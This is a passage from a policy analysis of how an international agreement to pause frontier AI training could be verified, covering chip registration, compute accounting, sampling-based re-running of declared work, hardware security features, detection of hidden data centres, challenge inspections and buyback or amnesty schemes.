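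Governments could begin by restricting research funding, which raises fewer constitutional problems. In 2014 the United States paused federal funding for experiments that make certain viruses more dangerous, without banning the experiments. That approach would have little effect on AI companies, which pay for their own research. Scientists can also restrain themselves. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists agreed to avoid some especially risky experiments with recombinant DNA. AI companies may be less willing to do the same because they have hundreds of billions of dollars at stake, which the biologists did not.

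Surveillance is a more serious objection. Some mechanisms on Scher's list involve installing monitoring software on researchers' computers, confining researchers to secured rooms without personal phones, or sending undercover agents to test their loyalty. He warns that governments could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence could give far more power to whoever controlled it. That argument persuades only people who already expect superintelligence, and it does not justify every item on the list. Automated review of an organisation's code is much less intrusive than following its former employees for decades.

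States could also pay researchers to work on something else. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States and its partners set up the International Science and Technology Center, which funded peaceful work for weapons scientists so that they would not sell their skills abroad. There are a few thousand leading AI researchers, so a similar programme would be expensive but affordable. It would also give the researchers a reason to stay in contact with inspectors.

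The overlap with safety research is harder to resolve, because the purpose of a pause is to give that research time. Work on making models follow human instructions has also made them more useful. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Under Article VIII, such a result could count as a dramatic reduction in the computing required. That article permits work on specific applications but does not mention safety research. Article IV lets the technical body exempt activities such as safety evaluations, but only from the training limits. Members could classify safety research as controlled rather than prohibited, approve it quickly, and limit the publication of methods that also raise capability. Inspectors would still have to decide which projects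 were really about safety.

### Lowering the cap instead

Members could leave research unrestricted and tighten the hardware limits as training methods improve. Nobody would have to monitor researchers or judge their ideas. Inspectors would also learn from published papers how fast methods were improving, whereas under a ban they would have to guess what secret teams had discovered.

The limits eventually become too low to enforce, although this may take longer than the threefold rate implies. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Gundlach and colleagues found that efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier, counting only pre-training. At the 1.5-fold rate, the limit on undeclared clusters would stay above one H100 for almost seven years, compared with two and a half at the threefold rate. Distillation from stronger models could make that period much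 shorter.

Regulators can lower the limits to keep up with steady gains in training efficiency, but not with a sudden jump. If someone published a method that made training ten times as efficient, every undeclared cluster could use it immediately, while owners would need weeks or months to hand over the chips that exceeded a new limit. Unrestricted research would also add to the overhang.

For a pause of a few years, the best compromise is probably to combine the list of approved techniques with a falling limit on undeclared clusters. If declared clusters could use only older methods, members would not have to keep lowering the training cap on those clusters, and most researchers could work without surveillance. Distributed training is the only field of research worth restricting from the start. A halt meant to last decades would need the wider ban, because even the slowest of these rates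 of progress would eventually make a single chip dangerous.

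## Checking what declared chips are used for

A list of approved training methods is useful only if inspectors can tell what the declared clusters are running. They can't tell by looking, because a rack of chips training a banned model looks the same as a rack running a model for customers. Members therefore have to register the chips, bring them into facilities open to monitoring, confirm the inventory, and then check what the chips are running. Earlier arms control offers good precedents for every step except the last.

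### Registering and gathering the chips

Article V of the draft by Scher and colleagues gives each member 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, move it into a declared facility and submit a register. The register lists each site's location, the type, number and serial numbers of its chips, and the links between them. Members update it every 90 days. Owners must give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving chips, and inspectors may watch the transfer.

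Private owners would still own their chips. A large data centre could stay where it is and admit inspectors, while a firm with a few dozen chips might have to move them to a bigger site and use them remotely. If a member had too many sites to monitor, the technical body could order it to merge some. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only this one requires consolidation. Scher and colleagues see no other workable option for now, short of destroying the chips, because current chips have too little built-in security for inspectors to monitor them remotely.

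Under a low training cap, 120 days is a long time to wait for monitoring to begin. In that time, a site with 100,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed could perform 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for 400 training runs at the draft's limit of 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues mention a staged alternative, in which sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would have 10 days and those with more than 10,000 would have another 30. They worry that stages would give states more opportunity to hide chips. But the largest sites are the hardest to hide and could do the most computing before monitoring begins, so a shorter deadline for them seems worthwhile if the 120-day deadline still applies to everyone else.

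### Confirming the inventory

Inspectors compare the register with the chips in the racks, but they don't have to check every chip. If 1% of the registered chips are missing, a random check of 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. Inspectors have to visit sites at the same time, or leave cameras there, so that an owner cannot show them the same chips twice. Between visits, cameras and seals show whether anyone has opened a rack or removed a server. Seals combined with a power meter can prove that chips have stayed switched off, but inspectors cannot use them to tell what running chips are doing.

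Scher and Thiergart describe a remote alternative in which a chip answers signals from servers around the world, and the delays show roughly where it is. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within a millisecond of the server's signal is less than 100 kilometres away. Owners of sensitive sites may prefer this method because it reveals only a general location. However, it relies on the chip's secret key and fails if anyone extracts that key.

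Occasional visits are not enough to check what chips are used for. The draft suggests that every site be within 12 hours of an international airport, but 100,000 H100s can finish a 10²⁴ FLOP run in seven hours. Article VII therefore requires continuous monitoring on site. Scher and colleagues point to American slaughterhouses, which may not operate unless federal inspectors are present. A similar rule for data centres would make them stop work when an inspector is absent, so the operator would bear the consequences.

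### Power, network traffic and limited links

Inspectors can use a power meter on each rack to estimate how much computation the chips have done, then compare that with the work the operator declared. This is called compute accounting. If the declared jobs should have used much less electricity, or finished much sooner, the operator has probably left something out. It is hard to know how fast an honestly declared job should run and how much power it should use, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this as an open research problem.

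Small errors in accounting for a site's computation matter a lot when the cap is low. A site with 100,000 H100s performs about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year at 40% of full speed. If inspectors could account for that total to within 2%, the operator could still hide 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for 25 runs at a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. The same error would be harmless under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 40 times the hidden amount.

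Power use can also help inspectors distinguish training from inference. In training, thousands of chips compute and then exchange results in step, so their power use rises and falls together. Power use during inference varies with customer demand. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone would expose a government trying to disguise its training. Temporary access to the operator's code would help, because inspectors could record the patterns that known jobs produce.

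Network taps provide more detail by copying a random sample of the data passing between servers. Inspectors then check whether the declared job would produce that traffic. These taps miss data exchanged between chips in the same server, and tapping every link would require redesigning some of the most advanced equipment in the facility. Inspectors also cannot read encrypted traffic unless the operator shares the key.

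Members could instead limit the connections between groups of chips so that large-scale training becomes impractical. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow connection to everything else. Running at a tenth of full speed, 128 H100s could produce about 64,000 tokens a second with the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples. At four bytes per token, that is about 2 megabits a second, so a limit of 10 megabits a second would be enough for this output. But to train together, groups of 128 chips would have to exchange 200 gigabytes of adjustments to the model, and each exchange would take 44 hours at that limit. Even if the groups exchanged adjustments only every 500 steps, with a million tokens per step, they would compute for less than two hours and then wait almost two days.

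This approach is attractive because inspectors only have to check cables and switches, and the operator can keep its code private. But the limit does not affect a run that fits inside one group. At 40% of full speed, 128 H100s reach 10²² FLOP in a little over two days, 10²⁴ in about seven and a half months, and 10²⁵ in about six years. Enforcing the draft's thresholds would require much smaller groups, or inspectors would also have to check the work inside each group.

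### Re-running the declared work

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how inspectors could check the training itself. During training, each chip holds part of the model's parameters. Built-in software would pause each chip at random moments, about once every ten days, copy those parameters to storage, and record a cryptographic fingerprint of the copy where the owner could not alter it. The operator would also keep a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and a series of intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would later choose chips at random, check them for tampering, read the fingerprints, and ask for the transcripts of the training runs that produced them.

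To test a transcript, inspectors load one intermediate version of the model, repeat the next stretch of training, and check whether the result matches the next version. Someone who had trained a banned model would need to invent a harmless transcript that produced the same model weights, which Shavit thinks would be very difficult. However, a repeated run rarely matches exactly, because chips working in parallel round their results slightly differently. Inspectors therefore have to tolerate small differences, and a forger can try to stay within that margin. Researchers have developed tests against some forgeries, but Baker and colleagues still list detecting deliberately deceptive code and data as an unsolved problem.

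Shavit also calculated that inspectors would have to sample 771 chips a year from an owner with 100,000 H100s to have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within a month of its end. For the whole world, he estimated 232,000 samples a year, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the IAEA's 280 in 2021.

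A lower training threshold would require many more inspectors. With Shavit's formula and the 40 million H100s assumed earlier for the production cap, a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP requires about three million samples a year and 3,000 inspectors, while a threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP requires about 3,000 samples and three inspectors. His guarantee covers only runs at least twice as large as the threshold, so to catch smaller violations, inspectors would have to use a lower threshold in the formula and take more samples.

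Shavit's method also has problems that better sampling would not solve. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. AI chips can do other work, such as climate modelling, and he found no simple way to distinguish that work from training, so some chips would have to be exempt. Common sense would catch the crudest false claims, and Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be suspicious if a major AI company says it used a billion dollars' worth of computing for weather simulations.

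### A sampling example

Inspectors can also sample periods of work instead of chips. Suppose an operator declares what each chip did in every hour of the year, and a share *f* of those chip-hours is falsely declared. Each random check has a probability of 1 − *f* of landing on an honest record. If inspectors check *n* records, then:

chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

The table applies this to a site with 100,000 H100s, which provides 876 million chip-hours a year. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP uses about 694,000 of those chip-hours at 40% of full speed.

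| Hidden training in a year | Share of chip-hours falsely declared | Checks for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.08% | 3,778 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.8% | 377 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 7.9% | 37 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 79% | 2 |

Even 3,778 checks would be feasible. If every sampled hour came from a 1,000-chip job, and inspectors had to rerun the full hour on all 1,000 chips, the checks would take 3.8 million chip-hours, which about 430 chips could supply in a year.

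The formula assumes that the operator submits its records, or fingerprints of them, before it learns which hours the inspectors will choose. The records also have to be complete, because inspectors cannot sample an hour that the operator left out, so they need compute accounting or snapshots as well. A violator will try to evade whichever check is weakest. If re-running has a 95% chance of exposing a false record, but compute accounting has only a 60% chance of exposing unrecorded work, the chance of detection is effectively 60%.

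Each check must also be reliable. If it exposes only half of the false records that inspectors examine, they need about twice as many checks. If a forgery passes every time, more checks will not catch it. If 1% of honest records fail because of rounding or clerical mistakes, 3,778 checks would produce about 38 false alarms a year at an innocent site. Baker and colleagues would respond to unclear results first by requesting clarification, then by investigating more closely, and finally by temporarily shutting down the cluster or imposing partial penalties.

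A violator could spread the hidden work across many sites, but this would make little difference if inspectors sampled every site at the same rate. If they skipped some sites, the violator would use those. Shavit recommends treating all owners as one large owner when companies might be cooperating, especially under government pressure.

Sampling also finds violations only after they have happened. Inspectors who made 315 checks a month would have a 95% chance of detecting a 10²⁴ FLOP run in the month it took place, but by then the developer could have had the model for weeks. The risk of exposure may deter a company, but a government that expects a decisive advantage may accept it. To prevent a run, members need advance approval, limited links, or hardware that blocks unapproved work.

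### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes it harder to check what chips are used for, because the model generates much of its training data by inference. The chips do the same calculations whether they are solving a problem for a customer or producing an attempt for the next round of training.

In the earlier example of 12.5 million attempts, each 10,000 tokens long, much of the work can look like inference. Generating the attempts takes only a quarter of the FLOP, but chips usually run less efficiently when they generate text. If they run at 10% of full speed during generation and 40% during training, generation takes up 57% of the chip time. If the developer generates eight attempts for each one it trains on, that share rises to 91%, and an operator could truthfully describe nine-tenths of the site's work as inference.

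Limited links are also less effective here. The 12.5 million attempts take up about 500 gigabytes as text, the size of two and a half copies of the model. A group of chips behind a slow connection could produce attempts and send them to a smaller training cluster elsewhere. Sending the updated model back would be harder, since each copy would take 44 hours at the speed assumed earlier. This would slow training but not stop it, because developers can train on attempts from a slightly outdated version of the model.

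The draft by Scher and colleagues includes reinforcement learning in its definition of training, but it does not specify whether the computation used to generate attempts counts toward the cap. It should count, because otherwise developers would have a reason to shift as much work as possible into generation.

Inspectors could check for this by identifying the model the chips are running. Shavit notes that his snapshots would work for inference too. If members registered a fingerprint of every permitted model, a snapshot from a chip declared for inference should match one of them. This would catch a developer who sent an updated model to the inference chips every few days, because the new versions would not match. It would not catch one who used a fixed, permitted model to generate training data for a different model. To detect that, inspectors would have to follow the text itself, which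 is easy to copy and may include customers' private conversations.

### Checks built into the hardware

A chip that could reliably report its own activity would avoid much of this guesswork. A feature called secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software. That software could record which program, data and model the chip used, and sign the record with a secret key. Another feature, confidential computing, lets two parties run an agreed test on encrypted data without either seeing the other's secrets. Baker and colleagues report that Nvidia, Huawei, Google and other companies have built or announced versions of it. The UK's AI Security Institute has used confidential computing in a pilot with Anthropic to test a model's safety confidentially.

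The pilot involved willing partners, whereas treaty inspectors might face a government that owns the chips and can work on them undisturbed for months. Such security features have a poor record even against attackers with few resources. In 2020 a graduate student broke a certified Intel security module with a laptop, and in 2024 Intel counted 55 new vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's related technologies. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with new software, but others are permanent, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

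Engineers could instead attach a separate secure processor to existing chips. In one design, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), this processor compares the contents of the chip's memory with the declared work and controls which other chips the chip may connect to. Both sit in a case that destroys the chip if someone tries to open it. Designers can keep such a processor simple and let both sides examine it, which is hard to do with a leading AI chip.

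Some designs would also enforce the rules. A chip might slow down or stop unless it regularly received a signed licence, and Article VII of the draft allows the governing council to deactivate chips remotely. Owners would worry that a rival could use such controls to shut down hospitals or military systems. The American and Chinese vetoes on the council partly reduce that risk, but either country could also use its veto to protect its own chips, so remote deactivation would work mainly against third countries.

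### What is ready

| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, cameras and seals | Chips are present, or switched off | Available now |
| Power measurement | Rough amount of computation | Meters exist, but interpreting them is still a research problem |
| Limited links | Chips cannot join a larger training run | Minor changes to existing equipment |
| Network taps | Traffic fits the declared work | Suitable devices and analysis still to be developed |
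| Re-running samples | Declared work gave the declared result | Research protocols; no shared cluster that both sides trust |
| Added secure processor | Chip's memory fits the declared work | Under two years to design and test, then retrofitting |
| Security built into chips | Exact program, data and model | Weak versions on sale; strong ones need two to five years, then perhaps four to spread |

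The development times come from studies published in 2024 and 2025, and they assume that someone does the work. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues left an early 2024 estimate unchanged because they knew of no significant progress. Funding has been small. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million for hardware mechanisms announced in 2025. In 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten still called it an open question whether devices outside the chip could cover every older chip model.

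The proposals they compared reflect this uneven progress. Seven of the eight include on-site inspectors, but only three would re-run declared work. Harack and others (2025), for example, propose combining inspectors, cameras, devices on and around the chips, and cryptographic proof of training.

An agreement signed soon would therefore depend on having people in data centres. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Where it cannot, Article VII requires the operator to switch the chips off until inspectors have a method that works. Koopmanschap and Barten consider declared facilities the easiest part of an agreement to control, because inspectors can always fall back on a shutdown. That is true technically, but a company that had to switch off its customers' service would put heavy pressure on its government to accept a weaker check.

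### How much secrecy to give up

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site, where they might also be able to spy. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. As an article in War on the Rocks points out, these numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept rather than any finding from seismology. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

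AI inspectors would face the same problem. In the sampling example, a 95% chance of detecting a 10²⁴ FLOP run requires 3,778 checks and a 90% chance requires 2,904, but governments have to decide which is enough. Each additional kind of check could also expose more sensitive information. Inspectors who measured chip numbers, links and network traffic could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do military work, and how a leading company trains its models.

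Privacy-preserving designs try to show inspectors only the result. Baker and colleagues describe a small shared cluster for re-running samples. The inspectors supply and guard the machines so that they can trust the result. The operator controls the room, blocks radio signals and searches people as they leave, so that only the agreed answer gets out. If each of the 3,778 checks produced only a yes or no, a year's answers would total less than 500 bytes, compared with 200 gigabytes for the example model.

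Fixed tests are the most private, though they may miss an unfamiliar kind of cheating. Human auditors can follow up on something odd, but they remember what they have seen. For this reason, Baker and colleagues mention Harack and others' idea of isolating volunteer auditors. They also suggest AI auditors. Inspectors could erase these systems' memory afterwards, but it is unclear when the systems will be reliable enough.

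War on the Rocks doubts that any design can fully separate evidence of compliance from secrets when the opponent is a capable state. Even summary reports may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its chips are, particularly when combined with satellite images and hiring records. Governments can also keep the data and analyse it later with better AI. This objection is stronger against continuous power and network readings than against a monthly batch of yes-or-no answers, but monthly results would give members less warning of a violation.

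Rivals have revealed a lot of sensitive information to each other before. Under the 1991 START I treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share almost all the data that their missiles transmitted during test flights, along with the equipment needed to read it. That data showed how a finished weapon performed, whereas a rival could immediately use a copied AI model or training method.

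Military and intelligence data centres are the hardest to check. The draft would allow more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites. This concession adds little risk under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, because a military site with 10,000 H100s would need almost eight years to reach it. The same site could finish a 10²⁴ FLOP run in three days, so an agreement with that lower cap would need nearly as much assurance about military sites as about commercial ones.

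## Finding chips that were never declared

Inspectors can only check how a chip is used if they know it exists. By the time an agreement starts, chipmakers will have sold the equivalent of tens of millions of H100s that no inspector counted. Production accounting lets inspectors follow a new chip from the packaging plant to its rack, but they have no such record for a chip that a company bought in 2024 and has since moved or resold.

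If members track all new production, no further chips can reach hidden sites, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out. Inspectors then have to do most of this search only once, for chips that were already missing on the first day. Those chips will wear out within a few years.

### Known owners and known buildings

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's accounting of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them and attributed another 1.12 million to Chinese buyers as a group. The remaining 3.36 million had smaller or unknown owners. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI had found the buildings that held 15% of the total.

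The 15% is out of date and seems to be a share of a different total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gave that figure in November 2025 for 13 American sites, which held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then. For the end of March 2026, a later Epoch AI analysis, *Largest AI Data Center*, compared 5.2 million H100-equivalents at known sites with a world total of 20.2 million, a share of 26%. So the 20.2 million is probably a count of H100-equivalents, not physical chips.

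Coverage has since risen. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports 44% across 86 sites in September, and Epoch AI's methodology reports 46% on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. If the world has 40 million H100-equivalents, as assumed earlier, about 22 million are in places Epoch AI has not identified, and the interval allows for anything from 8 million to 28 million.

In March 2026, AI chips equivalent to at least 10.5 million H100s had a known owner but no known building. Most of these chips are not hidden. Epoch AI looks for the largest data centres first, mostly in the United States, and generally leaves out those that opened before 2024. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so inspectors could find most of the chips by asking a few large companies where they are.

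An unknown owner isn't evidence of concealment. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* relies on company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports, and groups unidentified buyers under "Other". A regional cloud company that never announces its purchases would fall under "Other" even if it had nothing to hide.

But a chip with a known owner can still be missing from the register, for example if a government orders a company not to declare it. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more research could trace much of the untraced 4.5 million. They estimate that on the order of a million chips would remain, and they treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound holds only if the known owners declare all their chips. Epoch AI's figures also exclude unsold stock, and its total for China excludes smuggled chips.

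### What inspectors can detect at each size

Satellite images can reveal a large data centre by its cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substation. Epoch AI usually knows roughly where to look, because a company announcement, news report or permit has already named the area. For example, its researchers found several Amazon buildings in Mississippi after *The New York Times* reported that the company was building there. A secret government site would provide fewer such leads.

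There is much less public evidence for China. In mid-2026, Epoch AI's data on the size of each site included only one Chinese location, Alibaba's data centre at Zhangbei. The data centre held about 130,000 H100-equivalents, or 12% of the 1.12 million attributed to Chinese buyers.

The table gives approximate detection limits for sites that nobody is trying to hide, based mainly on Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis.

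| Size in H100-equivalents | Satellite images | Power records | Human sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (about 100 MW) | Reliable | Stands out, along with its power lines | Many staff and suppliers, often press reports |
| 10,000 (10 MW) | Mostly reliable | Visible to the utility, but similar to some factories and cryptocurrency mines | Fewer staff and less publicity |
| 1,000 (1 MW) | Hard to distinguish from a hospital or supermarket | Similar to thousands of other customers | Few people know about it |
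| 100 (0.1 MW) | No distinctive feature | Similar to millions of other customers | A handful of people know about it |

Smaller sites are harder to detect by satellite because their cooling equipment looks ordinary. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 MW of heat, so it needs cooling towers or large chillers, but the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building looks odd. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chiller as a hotel, and one with 100 fits entirely in a 12-metre container.

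Inspectors can use power records to narrow the search, but they need the local utility's cooperation to get them. They would then have to visit the candidate sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Pilz and Heim (2023) of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. If a team can inspect one site a week for 50 weeks a year, covering every site above 10 MW in a year would take at most 27 teams. Covering every site above 0.1 MW would take 200 to 600. These team numbers are probably too low, because the 2023 estimate missed many Chinese data centres and did not include other buildings with similar power use.

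Below about 1,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors must rely mostly on documents and people. Scher and colleagues consider sales records and whistleblowers very useful to international inspectors at every size down to 16 H100-equivalents. Even a classified programme probably bought its chips through a traceable supplier. Inspectors could check a sample of sales by server makers such as Dell and Supermicro against the register, and interview the technicians who install cooling systems. The usefulness ratings are Scher and colleagues' own judgements, and nobody has tested the methods against a state that wants to deceive inspectors.

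Scher and Thiergart would focus on tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because several small sites can now train a model together. A search that found every large data centre would still miss chips spread across small ones.

### How good the evidence is

The 10,000 figure for satellite images is based on a single open study. Clymer (2025) built a classifier, a program that identifies data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the classifier found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW).

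The sample included no site between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real detection limit could be well below 10,000 H100-equivalents. Four misses are also weak evidence that smaller sites are undetectable, because a program that found half of them would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. Intelligence agencies may do better than an open study, since they have sharper images and can combine them with other sources. Scher and colleagues think these agencies can probably find sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they are unsure about sites of 1,000.

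The limit could also be too optimistic. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors cannot rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state is actively hiding it.

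### How quickly a hidden site could break the cap

The limit of 16 chips in the draft by Scher and colleagues assumes 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation. On the same assumptions, a hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents has a working speed of:

10,000 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 9.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

It would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours and 10²⁶ FLOP in about 117 days. With 16-bit numbers and the 40% utilisation used in most of the earlier examples, it would take two and a half times as long.

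| Hidden H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days | 3.2 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 100 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years | 320 years |

Scher and colleagues take these times into account in an appendix on locating chips. Authorities would start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, and would finish the rest within two years. Each deadline falls just before the smallest cluster in its group could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run, but larger clusters in the group could finish much sooner. One with 9,000 H100-equivalents could finish in 31 hours, more than a week before its deadline. The two-year schedule also conflicts with the 120-day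 deadline in Article V. The drafters should either extend the 120-day deadline for the smallest clusters or explain how states could meet it.

The choice of training cap determines how small a site inspectors have to find. Suppose they need a year to locate a hidden site through sales records, interviews and tip-offs. The largest cluster that could run for the whole year without exceeding the cap would be:

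10²⁴ FLOP: 32 H100-equivalents

10²⁵ FLOP: 320

10²⁶ FLOP: 3,200

10²⁷ FLOP: 32,000

Of these four caps, inspectors can rely mainly on satellites only under the cap of 10²⁷ FLOP. Under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, they would have to find sites of a little over 3 MW, about the size of the largest site that Clymer's program missed. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to find clusters that fit in an ordinary server room.

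A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP may still be the right choice if 10²⁷ FLOP is enough to train a dangerous model. Inspectors could enforce it at declared sites, where most chips would be, but members could not be confident that nobody was breaking it elsewhere. They would have to rely on informants and penalties to deter small secret training runs, and accept some risk that these would happen anyway.

The higher cap may not stay easy to verify for long. If training methods become three times as efficient each year and members lower the cap to match, the 32,000 in the list falls below 10,000 after about 13 months. At 1.5 times a year, the slower rate mentioned earlier for small-scale training, that drop would take nearly three years.

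### Why production should be tracked early

Inspectors may later have to look for any chip sold before tracking begins. Suppose 1% of those chips end up undeclared. With a stock of 40 million H100-equivalents, 400,000 would be missing if tracking began today. If it began a year later, after the stock had grown 2.5-fold, a million would be missing.

A production cap would reduce the number of missing chips if the tracking system were not ready. Under the cap of 12 million a year from the earlier example, the stock would be about 50 million after a year, and 500,000 would be missing. Once inspectors can reliably follow each chip from the factory, extra production adds few missing chips, so for this purpose an early cap mainly substitutes for tracking.

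Tracking also makes hidden sites less dangerous over time, because their owners cannot easily replace chips that fail. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three years, just under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP. If its owner could obtain newer, more efficient chips, they could do several times as much computing within five years using the same building and power supply.

Governments can start this work before they agree on any limits. Scher and colleagues suggest that states begin locating their own clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents and voluntarily tell each other where the largest ones are. Governments could also require sellers to record each chip's serial number and buyer. This would be much less controversial than a production cap, and inspectors would need the same records under any of the proposed agreements.

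### Challenge inspections

If intelligence or a tip-off points to an undeclared site, another country needs a way to check it. Article X of the draft by Scher and colleagues provides for challenge inspections. Once the governing council approves one, the host country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Until the inspectors enter, officials can watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. Both the accusing and the accused country must approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

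Twenty inspections would be unlikely to find hidden chips without good leads. If 1,000 buildings in a country matched the description of a small data centre and one of them held hidden chips, 20 random visits would have a 2% chance of finding it. If each inspection instead followed a lead with a 10% chance of being right, the chance of finding at least one hidden site would be 88%.

If the cap is low, the procedure may also take longer than a prohibited training run. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only 28 hours to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the model could be finished before the council had considered the evidence. Inspectors could still seize the chips and perhaps prevent another run. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP at the same site would take almost four months, so inspectors would have more time to stop it.

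These inspections are modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which have a discouraging record. Any member can demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it within 12 hours. Yet no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Even after repeated chemical attacks in Syria, which joined in 2013, the convention's inspectorate investigated through fact-finding missions arranged with the Syrian government.

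This reluctance has several plausible explanations. A challenge inspection is a public accusation, which embarrasses the accuser if inspectors find nothing. The request may also expose an intelligence source, and the accused country may demand an inspection in return. An AI agreement would have the same problems, as well as the American and Chinese vetoes. Adopting the chemical convention's voting rule would remove those vetoes, but the convention's history suggests that countries might still hesitate to request inspections.

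Inspections that do not require an accusation may be more useful. Under an agreement called the Additional Protocol, the IAEA can visit places outside its routine inspections, usually with 24 hours' notice, to check for undeclared nuclear activity. It makes such visits every year without implying that the country has done anything wrong. A compute agreement could give inspectors a yearly quota of visits to large power users and former data centres, and reserve challenge inspections for serious suspicions.

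### Rewards, amnesties and purchases

People who know about hidden chips include electricians, cooling engineers, delivery drivers and accountants as well as AI researchers, so the whistleblower protections in the draft by Scher and colleagues extend to suppliers and contractors. The draft does not include rewards for whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues suggest that states could offer them, but warn that some governments might see this as paying citizens to betray their country.

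If the chips are in private hands, the recovered hardware could fund the informant's reward. At $30,000 each, 100 H100s are worth $3 million, so a 10% reward would be $300,000. To discourage false reports, payment would have to depend on inspectors finding the chips. Rewards would be less effective for very small sites because only a few people know about them. If a government is hiding the chips, an informant may care more about safe passage abroad than about money. Scher and colleagues cite a 1992 American law that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states.

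Some owners would report their undeclared chips if an amnesty gave them a few months to do so without penalty. Governments could also buy the chips or offer cheap electricity to owners who move them to a declared facility. Scher and colleagues think this would be especially useful for clusters of about 16 to 100 H100-equivalents, which are the hardest for inspectors to find. They also suggest buying broken chips at a lower price, so that nobody can repair them and use them in secret.

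Buying the 400,000 H100-equivalents in the earlier example at $30,000 each would cost $12 billion, less than 2% of what the five largest American data-centre investors planned to spend in 2026. Used chips should cost less, unless a production cap raised their price. In that case, owners might keep their chips hidden and wait for a better offer. To discourage waiting, governments could set a price that fell each month on a fixed schedule. They could also pay only for chips made before the agreement began, so that nobody could profit by diverting new ones.

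New Zealand's 2019 gun buyback shows why sales records matter. After the Christchurch mosque shootings, owners handed in more than 50,000 newly banned firearms, but the country had no complete register of guns, so officials could not tell what share they had collected. Governments would be better able to judge what share of AI chips had been declared if they could get the sales records of chipmakers and server companies before the amnesty ended.

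An amnesty should cover governments too, since a first declaration can be wrong by accident or because an earlier leader chose to hide something. In 2003 Albania declared chemical weapons that its former communist government had left in bunkers. In 2011, after Muammar Gaddafi's fall, Libya's new authorities reported chemical weapons that he had hidden from inspectors for years. A compute agreement that punished every late declaration would discourage a new government from revealing what it had found.

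## Smuggling, rented computing and states outside the agreement

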